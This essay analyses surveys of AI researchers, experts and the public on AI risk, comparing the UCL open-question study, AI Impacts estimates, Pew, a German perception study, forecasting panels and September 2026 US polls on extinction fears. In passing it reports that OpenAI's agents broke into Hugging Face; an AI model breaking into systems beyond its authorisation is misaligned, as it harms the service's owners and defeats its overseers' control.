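This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys. Anyone with a recent paper under one of the four headings could receive an invitation, including scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI's effects. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The team published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025, and the paper followed a year later.

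### From 3,718 answers to 51 categories

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they read the answers and sorted them by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. The team then went through all the answers and assigned each one up to three categories. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper doesn't report how often a second coder would have made the same choices.

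The table shows the four most common worries and the five categories closest to existential risk, with figures from O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing employment |
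| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk ranks sixteenth in the full list, just behind the "black box" problem of models that nobody can explain (3.8%). This rank depends on how finely the coders divided the answers, since a fear that humans will lose control of a superintelligence could have been coded under any of the last five rows.

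Those five rows add up to 12.0%. Because one answer could carry several codes, the share of people who gave at least one such answer is between 4.0%, the largest single row, and 12.0%. It is probably nearer the top of that range. The four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them, so few of those answers were counted more than once. With the same amount of overlap, the share for the five rows would be about 11%.

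Even that is a generous count of people who fear a catastrophe. The paper's example for alignment and control is making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests, which could describe a hospital's software today. One answer under "advanced AI" says only that AGI is "the most interesting one". Between about one researcher in thirty and one in nine named something close to existential risk, depending on how broadly the answers are read.

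### How the same people can produce 5% and 0%

Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5%, and each names misuse as their chief worry. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would report that 0% worry most about extinction. Both results would be accurate, and no researcher would have contradicted themselves.

Conversely, another 100 researchers might each put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name it as their chief worry, because nothing else would be so final. Their median would be 1%, and the UCL figure would be 100%. This group would be less worried than the first by the median but far more worried by the UCL figure, so knowing one figure isn't enough to work out the other.

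The UCL data show the same effect. Respondents were also given a list of possible harms and could tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% more cybercrime. In the open question, where they had to name one thing, only 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% privacy. Most people who ticked misinformation were presumably still concerned about it but put something else first. So the 3.4% for existential risk doesn't mean that the other 96.6% dismiss it.

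Still, the two surveys are a little harder to reconcile than the example suggests. In AI Impacts' December 2024 wave, about a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25% or more. Most people who believe that would presumably mention it when asked what worries them most. If they all did, the share mentioning it in the UCL survey would be around 25%, twice the ceiling of 12%.

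The difference in samples may explain some of this, and so may the lack of a deadline in most versions of the AI Impacts question. A researcher may see a serious chance of humanity losing control in 200 years and worry more about next year's elections. People may also give a high number when a survey asks for a probability but rarely think about extinction otherwise. O'Donovan and colleagues would favour this last explanation. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Finding out would require asking the same people both questions, with half of them getting the open question first.

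Dietterich's complaint about the AI Impacts survey doesn't apply to the open question, because it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents. But it favours whatever is on people's minds that week, and a serious worry may not be the first one they think of.

### Belief in AGI

About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Existential risk or alignment was the chief worry of 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the chief worry of 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. The two groups had roughly 1,900 and 900 people, so gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

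This fits the pattern in Field's much smaller sample, where the most worried people also had the highest expectations of current methods. Someone who thinks AGI will never arrive may also be annoyed by people who promise it. But believing in AGI is not enough to make extinction a person's main worry, since 95% of believers named something else. The survey did not define AGI or specify a date.

Believers in AGI were more likely to fear catastrophe and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some may think a powerful technology is coming anyway and its benefits should come soon. The published figures don't show how many researchers hold both views.

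### Researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers to think very differently from the public. To test this, they borrowed questions from British surveys from 2023, mainly one by the Office for National Statistics.

They were right about benefits. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, which summarises a Nature article on the survey, reports that 54% of researchers and 13% of the British public expect more benefits than risks. Nine per cent of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Among the public, 36% did not believe that AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

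The two groups' views on harms were much closer. Misinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the top three concerns for both. Santa Cruz Works reports that 77% of researchers and 68% of the public were concerned about misinformation, and 65% of researchers and 71% of the public about personal data. Researchers ranked a loss of social contact fourth, while the public ranked worse customer service fourth. The public's gloomier overall view therefore seems to come largely from expecting fewer benefits, since expecting AI to improve medicine and schools gives people a reason to accept harms such as misinformation.

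The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and the public sample came from one country. But the team found no substantial difference between researchers based in Britain and the others on any major issue. The public survey data is also dated. Jack Stilgoe, who worked on the UCL survey and co-authored a newer one from King's College London, says people are becoming more concerned about AI. According to Roar News' *The Imminent Burst*, the newer survey covered 2,055 British adults, and the share who see more risks than benefits rose between 2023 and 2026.

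### Do researchers see AI as normal technology?

Much in the survey supports the team's reading. Nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question were about what people do with AI after it leaves the lab, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the harm to arise. Others were about concentrated power (3.9%), inequality (3.8%) and development for profit (3.2%). A majority of respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and two thirds wanted the people who create AI systems held responsible for their effects. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or image. These are the concerns of the disruption-focused position, and researchers raised many of them unprompted.

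However, the large categories are vaguer than they look. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. Misuse could mean a student cheating on an essay or a terrorist designing a virus, and Amodei, who does not see AI as a normal technology, lists misuse for bioterrorism among the main dangers. Some respondents were explicit, including one who feared what people do with much "more 'stupid' AI" rather than a rogue superintelligence. Others in the same category may have had something close to a catastrophe in mind.

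The finding that 51% of respondents think AGI is inevitable seems to conflict with the team's statement that researchers see AI as normal technology "rather than potential superintelligence". The two views are compatible if researchers expect AGI to come slowly or from something other than current approaches. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" thesis is about how fast AI spreads and whether people can keep it under control, and asking researchers for their chief worry doesn't directly test what they believe about either.

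The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed are 4.3% of the people it invited. Writing for AI Impacts in October 2025, Grace compared a UCL rate of 4% with her own 15%. The comparison is slightly unfair because her 15% includes everyone who answered any question. If only people who reached the end are counted, the rates are about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for hers, which is still a large difference.

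Grace also objected that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure the bias that arises when some kinds of people don't reply, and that it wasn't transparent about how it chose the population. The 2026 paper partly addresses this by explaining how the team found its names and mentioning the two reminders. It doesn't compare the people who answered with those who didn't, whereas *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does evaluate such bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer a survey like theirs are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

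The low response rate is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 3.4%, but it gives little reason to doubt that most researchers worry more about something other than extinction. If extinction were the chief worry of 10% of everyone invited, those people would have had to answer the survey about a third as often as everyone else to produce that figure, which is possible. If it were the chief worry of half, they would have had to answer about one twenty-eighth as often, which is very hard to believe.

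Most respondents (77%) worked at universities and research organisations, which raises the question of whether people in industry see the risks differently. Karanam reports that about 3% of each group named existential risk. But people in firms were more likely to name hype (7%, against 4% elsewhere) and to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

"Industry" includes every company whose staff post papers, though, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Staff at those few talk about the subject differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers who routinely debate odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or far higher. Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). These figures are also probabilities, not answers about what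 worries people most, and the people who state them in public may not be typical of their colleagues. The UCL survey provides little evidence about staff at these companies either way.

This is a problem for one of the team's broader claims. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research which found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, and they say their results support that idea for AI. By that reasoning, a survey should ask the people who train the largest models. A university researcher who has never had access to such a model before its release may be one step removed.

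Respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before replying. The paper came out about 20 months later, and within another six months OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Some researchers have surely changed their minds since the survey. But in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, most respondents still put human use of AI and its social effects first, though many also took the risk from self-improving AI seriously. Researchers may therefore have become more afraid of catastrophe without changing the order of their worries.

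O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This assumes that what worries most researchers is a good guide to what deserves attention. The team can't easily defend that assumption, because it criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. If researchers lack such knowledge, their 5% estimate and their silence about extinction are equally weak evidence about whether AI might destroy humanity.

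## The Pew study: asking experts and the public the same questions

Surveys of researchers alone don't show whether their views of AI are unusual. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked AI experts and ordinary Americans many of the same questions. The experts were far more hopeful, but both groups were equally worried about misinformation and bias and equally likely to fear that government would regulate too little. Later comparisons by other teams suggest that the two groups disagree most about AI's benefits, and that the public considers catastrophe more likely than experts do.

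### Who took part

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) defines an expert as anyone living in the United States whose work relates to AI and who presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and included FAccT and AIES, the ethics conferences that Margaret Mitchell criticised AI Impacts for leaving out. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 people, and 1,013 of them completed the survey between August and October 2024, a response rate of 12%. Few people replied to the first invitations, so Pew rewrote them and, after a small trial, added a $25 gift card.

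Of these experts, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university, and only 21% worked for a private company. Many were young academics, as 40% were students.

For the public's views, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 from a standing panel that it recruits mainly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Pew weighted their answers so that the sample matched the adult population in age, race, education, party and other traits. It couldn't do the same for the experts because nobody knows the make-up of the whole field, so the expert figures describe only the people who replied. The response rate for the public survey was only 3%, counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting by traits such as age can't correct for a shortage of people who dislike both AI and surveys.

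### Similar worries, different hopes

The table gives some of the paired results from McClain and colleagues. "Very concerned" combines the answers "extremely" and "very".

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States over 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
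| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Very concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI's role in my life | 55% | 57% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

The pattern resembles what the UCL team found when it compared researchers with the British public. Experts expected much more good from AI than the public did in most areas of life. For example, 74% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. The exceptions were news and elections, where few people in either group expected AI to help. More experts than members of the public expected AI to harm elections (61% compared with 50%).

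The two groups disagree more about job losses than about most other social harms, but experts aren't consistently more optimistic here either. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Experts were much more likely to expect losses among truck drivers (62%, against 33% of the public) and somewhat more likely to expect them among lawyers. The public was more likely to expect them among teachers and doctors. Some experts may think new jobs will replace the lost ones, since 19% expected AI to increase the total number of jobs, compared with 5% of the public.

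Pew used "control" to mean a person's say over AI in their own life, not humanity's control over advanced systems. Almost the same share of experts and the public wanted more of it, but 38% of experts were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 19% of the public. Another 26% of the public weren't sure what they wanted, compared with 4% of experts.

Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) also feared too little regulation more than too much. Yet most people in both samples had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and most doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. Among experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector.

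### Men and women among the experts

Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The gap was smaller among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected this. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI, and 50% of men and 27% of women thought that its designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well.

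Because three quarters of the experts were men, the overall figure of 56% mostly reflects men's opinions. If half the experts had been women, and the share expecting a positive effect had stayed at 63% among men and 36% among women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. The shortage of women therefore explains a small part of the experts' optimism. Expertise, or something that goes with it, matters more, since female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public.

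The survey doesn't show why female experts are more cautious. They may work more often on AI's harms, or they may expect to gain less from the technology. Some 64% of the female experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 81% of the men.

### The missing question about extinction

None of the questions Pew published from its public survey mentions extinction. The closest one is about how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. McClain and colleagues report that 35% of the public and 20% of experts considered this extremely or very likely, while 18% of the public and 46% of experts considered it unlikely.

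Major harm could mean an engineered epidemic, a war, a long series of fatal accidents or the end of humanity. People who hold the disruption-focused position and people who hold the doomer position could therefore both answer "very likely". At most a fifth of Pew's experts can think AI will very likely wipe out humanity within 20 years, because anyone who thinks so should also think major harm very likely.

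However, the question would miss many people who take extinction seriously. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the median in AI Impacts' latest wave, might reasonably choose "not too likely" if she expects no lesser disaster. Pew would then count her among the 46% who think major harm unlikely. In September 2026, pollsters asked Americans more directly about human survival.

The public was also more inclined to expect AI to think on its own. Four in ten Americans thought this extremely or very likely within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. People who expect this may find it easier to imagine AI turning on them.

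### Ambivalent and sceptical people

Pew also asked whether the growing use of AI made people more excited or more concerned. In both samples, 38% chose "equally concerned and excited". This answer could come from someone who feels both emotions strongly or from someone who hardly feels either. On a scale from 1 to 7, a person who rates both AI's risks and its benefits at 6 has a very different opinion from one who rates both at 2, even though the difference between risk and benefit is zero in each case.

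Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this problem in a survey of 2,352 scientists, whom they compared with the public. They used latent profile analysis, which assumes that a population contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical combination of answers. The method searches for the combinations and group sizes that would make the observed answers most probable, then estimates which group each respondent most likely belongs to. Researchers choose the number of groups and name them, so the groups are a convenient summary, and people near a boundary could fall on either side.

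Ambivalent people, in this scheme, see substantial risks and substantial benefits. They made up 40.9% of the scientists and 21.2% of the public. Sceptical people, who see the risks but not much benefit, made up 9.5% of the scientists and 25.3% of the public. The difference matters for policy. If a system diagnoses disease well but might leak medical records, an ambivalent patient has a reason to ask for safeguards, while a sceptical patient, who doubts that the diagnosis will be any better, has a reason to refuse the system.

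Together, the two groups make up 50.4% of the scientists and 46.5% of the public. If no other group rates the risks as high, scientists are about as likely as the public to see serious risks, and they differ from the public mainly on whether AI's benefits justify those risks. But neither label separates people who fear extinction from people who fear fraud.

In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults about AI. They saw both risks and benefits, much as respondents had in 2022.

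### Seventy-one possible futures

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) covers the end of humanity, which the Pew study did not. The paper, published in *AI & Society* in 2026, compares 119 academics who work on AI with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do or be in ten years. They judged how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how good or bad it was overall.

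Participants answered on six-point scales, which the team converted to scores from −100 to +100. For likelihood, −100 means "will not happen" and +100 means "will happen". These scores are not probabilities, so −76 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. The table gives the average likelihood scores for seven of the statements.

| Statement about AI in ten years | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
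| AI destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +90.5 | +67.7 |
| AI favours certain groups of people | +66.7 | +13.0 |
| AI destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |
| AI divides society | +43.8 | +42.4 |
| AI improves our health | +69.3 | +19.7 |

The academics thought catastrophe much less likely than the public did. But they thought several social harms more likely, including crime and discrimination, which are standard concerns of those who focus on social disruption.

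The result for jobs can be reconciled with Pew's finding that fewer experts than members of the public expected job losses, though the two appear to conflict. An academic could expect AI to destroy many jobs and create many others, and so tell Pew that the total will hardly change. The academics rated the German study's statement that AI creates many jobs at +16.0, while the public rated it at −30.5.

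The academics' scores for individual statements are shaky. Each of the 119 academics rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement was rated by about 25 of them. Brauner and colleagues recruited the academics partly through their own professional networks, and 77 of the 119 came from Germany.

A different problem with the public's scores is that some people probably answered in a hurry. Half of them finished in under ten minutes, although the survey included 75 ratings as well as questions about themselves. On the scale from bad to good, the public gave the destruction of humanity an average of −43.4, when one would expect something close to −100. The academics gave it −80.8. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful judgements. Random answers pull an average towards zero, so the public's true average for the likelihood of extinction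 may be lower than −19.8. But random answers can't push an average past zero, so the score of +18.1 for losing control of AI is harder to dismiss, and it is on the opposite side of the midpoint from the academics' score.

Across all 71 statements, the academics rated AI as more useful than the public did (+15.3 against −5.2) and less risky (+19.3 against +34.7). When Brauner and colleagues predicted each person's overall opinion from their ratings of risk and benefit, benefit counted about three times as much as risk for academics, but about twice as much for the public. So if an academic and a member of the public agreed on how risky and useful AI was, the risk would tend to lower the academic's overall opinion less.

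### Who expects AI to advance faster

The public might be more afraid because it expects powerful AI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about timing. Superforecasters have mostly proved their skill on world events and may not be as good at forecasting AI. According to the institute's paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing, so their answers are at least more considered than the quick ratings in the German study.

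The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports results from the eighth survey. Some of the survey's questions use a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Panelists forecast when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

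The three groups hardly differed about the near future. AI was at 1.5 hours when the survey took place, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes slightly more than one doubling, as does going from 3.4 to 8. Experts expected the first increase within months but thought the second would take three years or more. The public expected one doubling by the end of 2026 and thought the remaining one and a half would take about ten more years. These are medians from separate questions, so nobody on the panel necessarily held that exact view. Still, the public seems to expect a sharp slowdown, while superforecasters expect a much milder one.

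Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for AGI, which the Institute defines as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' answers together imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

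These are forecasts of what a panel will conclude, which are easy to confuse with forecasts of the technology itself. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake with an earlier question. After readers noticed, it revised *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, and the accompanying report.

Expectations about the speed of AI progress don't explain why the public is more afraid than experts. On METR's measure, the public expects slower progress, which on its own should make it less worried about the next 20 years. Slower progress could explain some of the public's doubts about benefits, since AI would do less for medicine or productivity by 2044. But it should also mean fewer lost jobs, and Pew found that the public expects more job losses than experts do.

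Experts and the public differ most in the benefits they expect from AI. In Pew's survey, the gap between them was 39 percentage points in the share expecting a positive effect on the country and 20 points in the share expecting a negative one. In the German study, the gap in average ratings was also larger for usefulness (20.5 points) than for risk (15.4). The groups disagree less about harm in general because their differences over specific harms partly cancel out. The public is more afraid of losing control of AI, while the academics are more certain that people will misuse it.

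## Three American polls of September 2026

Pew published no question about extinction, but other pollsters asked Americans about human survival in September 2026. This was two months after the Hugging Face breach, as AI executives were calling for a slowdown. In one poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In another, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity, but only 17% thought this almost certain. These figures are compatible because people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. Fear of extinction and fear for jobs also seem to go together more than they compete.

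### What the pollsters asked

Public First, a London research firm, ran the earliest of the three polls for Politico from September 13 to 15, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. It questioned 2,064 adults online. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63% that the newspaper rounds up to two thirds. Asked to choose between two policies, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Another 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

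CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18 about harm to people from AI, a broader concern than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed it to stay competitive but wanted companies to slow down.

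In a national poll, Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The sample size (1,202 adults), dates (September 24 to 27) and margin of error (3.5 points) come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

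Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI were the bigger worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 40% of respondents must have had that concern without choosing autonomous agents as the bigger worry. Some may have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus. So the 52% who worried more about people than about machines can't all belong to the disruption-focused camp.

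### How 73%, 63% and 17% fit together

The same 100 people could produce both the Public First and Quinnipiac results without contradicting themselves. In the Public First survey, 17 would say destruction is almost certain, 20 would see a significant risk and 26 a moderate risk, while the other 37 would see less risk or say they don't know. If Quinnipiac then asked whether they were concerned, the first 63 might say yes, along with ten of the other 37 because even a small chance of losing everyone matters to them, for a total of 73.

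The real overlap may be messier, because someone who thinks the end is certain may also think worrying is useless and tell Quinnipiac that she isn't concerned. A "moderate" risk also has no number attached, so it could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. In other contexts, people would call a 5% chance of death enormous.

Only people who think catastrophe is probable could hold the doomer position. The 17% clearly think so, and some of the 20% who see a significant risk may too. If people meant what they said, then, between 17% and 37% think catastrophe is probable. Even 17% is surprisingly high, because 15% of the specialists surveyed for the Summit on Existential Security put the risk at 70% or more. It is hard to believe that the general public is at least as pessimistic as these specialists.

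Many people probably choose "almost certain" to express alarm or distrust of AI companies, not to make a forecast. An earlier poll, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), supports this. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

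Voters who say they fear extinction from AI but rank other issues higher may be sincere. They may expect extinction a century from now, or think no politician can prevent it, and so vote based on food prices. But voters who expected AI to kill their children within ten years would presumably rank it higher.

### Margin of error

A poll's margin of error measures how far its figures may be off because it happened to reach some people and not others. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Over many such polls, a range of that size on either side of the result would include the true figure about 95% of the time. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters usually publish the margin for that case.

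For 1,202 people, the formula gives 2.8 points. Quinnipiac's margin is 3.5, and weighting probably explains the difference. In a note on a July poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) explains that it weights its sample to match the population, as Pew does. If too few young men reply, for instance, each young man in the sample counts as more than one person. This corrects the balance but makes the result depend more on fewer people. An unweighted random sample of 784 people would have the same 3.5-point margin.

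The same calculation gives a margin of about 3.1 points for an answer of 73%, or a range from 70% to 76%. The 3-point difference between the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned has a margin of about 6 points, so either group could be larger. The 19-point gap between fear of people using AI and fear of autonomous agents is far too big to be due to chance.

Chance can't account for the difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and Public First's 63% either, since the margin of error on that gap is about 4 points. The wording, the ten days between the polls or the way each pollster found its respondents must explain most of it. Public First's published margin of 2.2 points is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,064. If Public First weighted its answers, as most pollsters do, the true margin is somewhat wider.

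A poll's margin of error doesn't account for badly worded questions or for people who refuse to take part because they dislike the subject. These problems can matter much more than sampling error.

### What wording did to the figures in 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on April 3 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults on April 14, partly to test whether different questions would give a similar result. In July, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution in AI deployment, and Axios published the results in *Exclusive poll* (2023). The table also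 includes a 2023 YouGov question about how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity.

| What people said about AI in 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| It could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% | Axios |
| They were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| It was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% | YouGov |
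| It was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| It was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| It was the most likely cause of extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

The wording of the questions helps explain why the results range from 4% to 75%, since public opinion can't have swung that far in four months. People can agree that AI "could eventually" be a threat even if they think such a threat is barely possible. If the question sets a deadline, people who expect the danger later won't agree, and a shorter deadline excludes more of them.

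The lowest figure comes from a question that made respondents choose among possible causes of extinction, much as the UCL team's open question made researchers choose among their worries. Someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to end humanity, but nuclear war slightly more likely, has to pick nuclear war, so the results don't record her opinion of AI.

Letting people choose more than one cause reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 citizens select up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55% selected nuclear war. When YouGov had people rate each cause separately in 2023, 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. So even the threat people find most plausible gets less support when they have to choose among causes, although opinion may also have changed in the two years between the polls.

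"Concerned" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the possibility is on someone's mind, or only that the outcome would be terrible if it happened. In the second sense, almost everyone ought to be very concerned about extinction from any cause. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI, in the same month that 46% told YouGov they were concerned about it ending the human race.

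Later polls show that comparing answers to different questions over time is misleading. Android Central reports a Yahoo and YouGov poll from autumn 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. The Argument's figure, about half a year later, was 27%. Differences in wording or in the people surveyed are a much more likely explanation than a halving of fear. Adding a condition to a question also raises agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that half of Americans think it very likely that such AI will cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who trust companies to include the safeguards can still agree with that statement.

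### Did fear rise?

Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 is close to the three in four who saw a possible threat in July 2023. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same, but the 73% alone isn't evidence that concern surged after the Hugging Face breach. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life don't suggest a surge either, since the 53% who expected AI to do them more harm than good in September was little different from the share in March.

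YouGov has repeated its 2023 question about AI ending the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a survey with almost the same wording in late 2024. Concern therefore probably fell before it rose again. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

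Other measures rose only slightly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But if the August sample was about as large, the three-point rise is within the margin of error.

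### Stop, pause or slow down

Support for a halt ranged from very few people in the CBS poll to 48% in Public First's, but the polls asked about different proposals. CBS asked about stopping AI completely. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Public First offered only a pause or continued development, so people who wanted something in between had to pick a side or say they didn't know. Given that choice, Quinnipiac's respondents would also have produced 48% support for a pause if all of the 30% and about four in ten of the 47% had picked it.

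Most Americans seem to want slower AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing it would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Axios had already reported 72% support for a slowdown in July 2023, before any AI incident as alarming as the Hugging Face breach.

People are less clear about what they would give up for it. Most CBS respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a slowdown unless China slows down too. When pollsters state the trade-off, large majorities choose safety. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important for the country than staying ahead, while 23% thought staying ahead was more important.

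### Party and age

In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze reports that 17% of each group thought this almost certain. The groups differed mainly in how many saw a significant risk, 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. They were further apart on policy, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favouring a pause.

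Party gaps are larger on some other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Yet CBS concluded from a survey in the same week that views don't closely follow age or party. Both findings can be right if the parties agree that there is a risk but disagree about how serious it is.

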